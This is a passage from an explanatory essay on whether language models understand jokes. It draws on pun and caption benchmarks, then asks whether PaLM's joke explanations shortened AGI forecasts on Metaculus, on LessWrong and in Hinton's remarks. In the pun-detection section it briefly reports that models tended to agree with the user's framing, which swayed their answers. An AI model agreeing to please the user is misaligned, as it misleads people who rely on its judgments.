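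In a third experiment, the researchers altered the 25 jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each one was. When they removed the wordplay but kept the question-and-answer form and the silly subject, it still called many of the sentences jokes. When they removed two of the three features, it never did, so the question-and-answer form alone wasn't enough. It also failed to recognise about half of the puns when they were rewritten as single statements with the wordplay intact. ChatGPT's classification therefore depended on a joke's form and subject as well as its wordplay.

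Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, did the same on a larger scale with models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They replaced the word that carried the double meaning in each of 200 puns, just as one could test the whale joke by changing "pods" to "groups". For example, in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", a pun on "drag on", they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". They then asked the models whether each sentence contained a pun.

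GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the sentences with a sound-alike such as "brag gone". Its best result on any kind of replacement was 59%, for words like "prolong". On ordinary sentences without puns, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, so they weren't calling everything a pun. The models also relied on stock phrases. On a standard test set, 98% of the sentences GPT-4o labelled as puns were puns, but this fell to 80% when every sentence used a formula common in punning, such as "I used to be a comedian, but".

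These results favour the view that models learn patterns of explanation and apply them too readily. They don't show that the models fail to understand real puns. A person who reads "brag gone" may well see which pun the writer was aiming for, but scoring a yes-or-no answer gives no credit for that. Zangari and Marcuzzo also suspect that the models tended to agree with the user.

Later work supports that suspicion in part. *I See What You Did There* (2026) reports on puns that combine an image with text. When the prompt favoured the answer "pun", GPT-5.1 recognised 93% of puns based on sound but correctly rejected only 38% of the non-puns. When the prompt favoured the opposite answer, correct rejections rose to 58% and recognition fell by less than three points. The prompt's wording therefore explains a good part of the error, but even with the better prompt, GPT-5.1 mistook about two in five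 non-puns for puns.

### Topical jokes, harder captions and newer models

Most of this research uses puns, which are not the hardest jokes to explain. For *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), Loakman, Thorne and Lin collected 600 jokes in four equal groups: puns on one word with two meanings, puns on words that sound alike, popular Reddit jokes that need only common sense, and Reddit jokes about people or events in the news. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, explained every joke. One of the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and from 0 to 5 for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both.

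GPT-4o did best, but no model was reliable on all four groups. Puns on a single word were easiest and topical jokes hardest. One joke suggested that Tide, a laundry brand, could afford a Super Bowl advertisement thanks to a new "teenage snack food market", a reference to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared one another to eat laundry pods. The large models identified the reference, but the small version of GPT-4o wrote that teenagers are messy eaters. The models generally lost more marks for omissions than for errors. PaLM's explanation of the joke about the excitable couple also leaves things out.

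Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, scored omissions directly. They listed the points that a correct explanation of each cartoon caption must contain, 499 in all. In one cartoon, a politician tells an audience of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the caption plays on both the insult and the literal animal. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, covered 87.5% of the points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered about 80%. The grader, a language model, agreed with human experts 92% of the time and tended to be lenient, so these scores are probably a little high.

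On the 100 points that models missed most often, o3 reached about 60%, though choosing points this way guarantees low scores. Every model missed one about an elf reading a message from Santa that goes "way, way beyond jolly", which casts Santa as a boss making an advance on an employee. Wordplay was slightly less common among these points than in the whole set, so the models more often missed an unstated connection than a double meaning.

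The same study contains the best evidence that explaining jokes takes more than a template for puns. Models that did well on abstract puzzles and science questions also tended to do well on the captions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose extra training in reasoning used only scientific and technical problems, explained the jokes better than the model it started from. That training should not have helped if explaining jokes only required having seen many explanations. But extended reasoning doesn't always help, since the reasoning models that Loakman and colleagues tested did worse than most of the others.

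Results from 2026 are more mixed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* that GPT-4o scored 82.3% on matching *New Yorker* captions, compared with 94% for humans. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the newer open models in their comparison, with 61.8%. That model came closer to people on a set of comics built on contradictions, choosing the right moral 84.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for people.

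*When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026) reports much lower figures for YouTube Shorts. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human annotators only 50% to 58% of the time on whether a clip was humorous. However, the models didn't have to explain anything, and humour is partly a matter of taste.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Narad and colleagues found that newer versions of a model generally beat older ones at explaining captions, so o3's 87.5% probably understates what the best current models can do. It is harder to guess whether those models are also better at recognising that a sentence contains no joke, because GPT-5.1 was poor at this although it scored above 90% on real puns.

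## Did the examples shorten AI timelines?

Some forecasts of human-level AI moved sharply earlier within two weeks of Google's announcement. The best record of this comes from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions about future events. It has two questions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, meaning roughly a system that can handle most intellectual tasks a person can. Scott Alexander discussed the easier question, on "weakly general AI", in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The predicted date had drifted around the 2040s for about a year, then moved up to 2033 in a week. Alexander called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and listed PaLM among three AI milestones that coincided with it.

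To count as weakly general, a single system must hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the page, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the harder question adds robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, and expertise in many fields. Its conversation test is also tougher, with judges spending two hours trying to identify the machine, according to the wording that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Neither question requires a system to explain a joke.

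*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported on 12 April that the Metaculus forecast for "the first AGI" had moved six years earlier, to 2036. This was probably an earlier stage of the same fall on the easier question, rather than a separate fall on the harder one. A commenter described the conditions as four tasks that AI had almost solved, which fits only the easier question. That question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, still has "first artificial general intelligence" in its web address, apparently from an older title. A list of forecasts from 20 April, posted in reply to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (Gaensbauer, 2022), has the harder question at 2045.

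| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early 2022 (approximate) | 2042 | 2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 |

The forecast for the harder question therefore seems to have moved too, by about 12 years. But the starting figure comes from The Decoder's 2023 article, which dates it only to "a year ago".

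### The "fire alarm" post

The most direct evidence that PaLM changed someone's mind is an anonymous post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) called on the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to treat dangerous AI as imminent. Citing "the past week's worth of papers", its author saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years.

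Leong counted four papers behind this alarm, but the surviving version of the post links to three pieces of work, starting with PaLM. The other two come from robotics researchers at Google. One used a language model to choose a robot's next action, and the other let language and vision models work together by exchanging text. The post's author thought that, with moderate further work, such advances could produce a system able to make long-term decisions and act on them. The post mentions neither PaLM's joke explanations nor its inference-chaining examples, though the latter are more relevant to the argument because a system that plans has to link several steps.

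On 10 April the author retracted the call for a fire alarm, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologising for it. The author now doubted that an alarm would lead to a coordinated effort, or that AGI built in this way would quickly improve itself. But the author stood by the stated probability and still thought the recent news had shortened timelines across the field of machine learning.

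### A bet against short timelines

Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded on 9 April by offering to bet up to $1,000 against this view. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both work on forecasting AI, listed seven events:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion.
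- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

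They bet that no more than one of these would happen. Tomás B. took the version that ran to 1 January 2026, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the version that ran to 1 January 2030 and risked $1,500 to win $500.

At those odds, Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two of the events would happen by 2030. A commenter pointed out that one could accept the post's 30% and still decline this bet. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI that likely should consider the events much more likely. Barnett himself expected to lose the 2030 version, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to expect a profit. Other commenters objected that money paid out in 2030 is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before then. The small number of takers is therefore poor evidence of what people believed.

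Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both conceded years before the deadlines and without waiting for two events to be confirmed. Barnett wrote in a retrospective that most of his conditions were much easier than he had thought. About 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine calculation, and the APPS tests could accept incorrect programs. He still thought he had judged one condition correctly, the dishwashing robot.

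PaLM contributed to Barnett's change of mind through its performance in mathematics. In the summer of 2022 Google released Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, which solved about half of the MATH problems, compared with a previous record of 6.9%. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. But he brought his date for AGI forward by only a few years, because he concluded that the problems were easy rather than that language models were surprisingly good at maths.

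His larger shift came in December, and he explained it in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022). After using several language models, including ChatGPT, he had come to think that long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier for them than he had believed. He also cited a forecasting model he had built, the returns from training larger systems, and the fact that almost everyone else was shortening their timelines. He did not name PaLM among his reasons. His median date for AI that transforms the economy was now 2047, down from around 2070.

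### Other explanations for the fall on Metaculus

Alexander's other two milestones were DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, and Chinchilla, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind. Chinchilla was published with evidence that laboratories had been training models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power by training a smaller model on more text. All three milestones came so close together that the Metaculus curve can't show how much of the fall was due to PaLM. Alexander doubted that any of them was a bigger step than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and found it odd that they had halved the time forecasters thought was left.

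Alexander also suspected that a blog post had influenced the forecasts. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, published "MIRI Announces New 'Death With Dignity' Strategy", in which he wrote that he had become extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving AI. MIRI is his research institute. Alexander thought the post added little about timelines, but that its emotional tone had frightened many LessWrong readers, some of whom also forecast on Metaculus. He worried about an information cascade, in which people in a small community move towards a persuasive member's view and then treat their agreement as further evidence.

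The number of forecasters also grew, from 284 to 354 in the month before 12 April, according to a comment on Leong's post. If all 70 newcomers had given very early dates, they would have moved an unweighted median to about the 38th percentile of the earlier predictions, even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind. Metaculus also gives recent predictions more weight, so on a question with 300 forecasters, about 17 new predictions are enough to move the date substantially.

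Newcomers may not be the whole explanation, because Metaculus's most successful forecasters also expected AGI early. In 2020, Metaculus opened a question on what date those forecasters would be giving for AGI on 1 July 2022, and the answer was June 2030. This doesn't show whether their forecast had changed since March.

The forecast date for weakly general AI had also been almost as early once before. It stood at 2032 in August 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, and then drifted later, so most of the drop in April 2022 reversed that drift. One commenter on Leong's post suggested that forecasters had grown more cautious as they waited for a GPT-4 that didn't appear, and then treated PaLM as its equivalent. If so, PaLM mattered because it showed that larger models were still improving, and its benchmark results could show that without the joke explanations.

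On the harder question, predicted dates may have started to fall before PaLM. In the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), the writer Gwern Branwen noted that a plot of past predictions rose through 2021, then fell steeply from about December. He wrote that PaLM and its contemporaries could easily have explained a fall that began after February 2022, but he could think of nothing pivotal in December. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, and suggested a possible cause in chain-of-thought prompting, which was beginning to attract attention around then. If that is right, the method behind PaLM's inference answers shortened timelines before PaLM was announced.

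### Was PaLM ahead of the trend?

Whether PaLM should have shortened timelines depends on what forecasters already expected from a model of its size. More than a year before PaLM, Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions. His follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), added PaLM's results to the same graph without refitting the curves. PaLM's average was almost exactly on the trend. It was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on the trend for common sense and reading comprehension. It was below the trend on question answering, filling in missing words and resolving ambiguous pronouns.

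Finnveden would have expected some improvement in training methods in the two years since GPT-3, so PaLM looked slightly disappointing. But he didn't put much weight on the average, which counted every benchmark equally. He also had to estimate PaLM's position on the graph from its size and training data, using scaling laws that Chinchilla had just called into question.

His comparison weakens the case that PaLM's general level was a surprise, but it doesn't cover joke explanation or arithmetic with written steps. Someone who had thought explaining jokes was far out of reach could reasonably have shortened their timeline after reading PaLM's explanations, even though the benchmark scores were as expected. How much would depend on how closely they thought this ability was tied to the others that AGI needs.

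Chinchilla did not clearly shorten timelines either. In the discussion below his post, Finnveden explained that it should shorten the timelines of people who extrapolate from benchmark scores, since the same computing power now gave better performance. But it should lengthen the timelines of people who estimate the computing power needed to train a model as large as the human brain, because such a model would now need much more training text. Finnveden calculated that this raised the median estimate of the computing power required by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300 times.

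### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example of someone who cited the jokes as a reason for shortening his timeline. On 1 May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. Two days later he gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". In interviews that month, he said PaLM's ability to explain jokes, his old test of understanding, was one of the things that had changed his mind.

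Hinton also gave a reason unrelated to jokes. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their parameters, so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge through speech and writing, which is far slower. Hinton had come to think that this might make digital intelligence better than the brain's. The joke explanations are evidence about how much the models of 2022 already understood, while easy sharing is a reason to expect later models to overtake people. A forecast of when that will happen could draw on both, but Hinton has not said by how many years each shortened his own.

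Hinton's public alarm came about 13 months after the PaLM paper, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared in between. The jokes may still have influenced him before then, since he was working at Google and said he left so that he could speak freely. But he recalled what had changed his mind only after those releases, and a single vivid example is easier to remember and retell than a gradual change of view.

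Hinton reportedly also tried a joke of his own on PaLM, so his surprise came at least partly from using the model. The worry that Google published only the successes therefore applies less to him than to other readers. But his reaction is also weaker evidence that the published examples shortened anyone's timeline, because most people could not use PaLM in 2022 and had to rely on the paper.

In August 2025 Hinton still thought 5 to 20 years was a reasonable bet. His range had therefore moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, despite two more years of rapid progress. When he returned to the jokes in June 2026, he used them to argue that chatbots understand what they are told, not to make a forecast.

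### The forecasts of 2022 by late 2026

Neither Metaculus question had resolved by October 2026, when Metaculus listed September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. These dates are about six and 15 years earlier than those listed in April 2022. If the newer dates are roughly right, the forecasters who changed their predictions that spring moved them in the right direction but not far enough. They may still have had poor reasons, since someone who joined out of panic after Yudkowsky's post would have improved the forecast as much as someone who had studied PaLM's results.

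The next big revision set the date too early, at least for the easier question. In 2023 The Decoder reported a forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, but that date passed with the question still open. A single missing demonstration keeps it open, however capable AI is in other respects. The same article gave October 2031 for general AI, and that date has changed by only a year since.

Barnett and Besiroglu would almost certainly have lost their bet if they had not conceded early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and models had passed 90% on MATH problems by then. Most forecasters shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, names Besiroglu as an exception. When a reader took the early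 concession as support for the fire-alarm post, Barnett replied that it depends on what one means by AGI. He had moved his date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, but his date for AI that radically transforms human life was still 2047.

Much of the variation in AGI forecasts still comes from differing definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the *State of AI Report*, which predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it, with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP's median date was 2050 for AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of using humans.

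The fire-alarm post's window of three to seven years runs from April 2025 to April 2029. Its author did not define "extremely dangerous", so nobody can score the forecast strictly, and a probability of 30% would be compatible with either outcome. Recent forecasts make 30% look more reasonable than it did to Barnett and Besiroglu. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably become able to replace a company's entire human research staff sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They revised their dates after an outside estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

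Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. Hinton made the opposite error in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks that forecast as missed. His May 2023 forecast of 5 to 20 years cannot be judged yet, since the earliest date in that range is May 2028.
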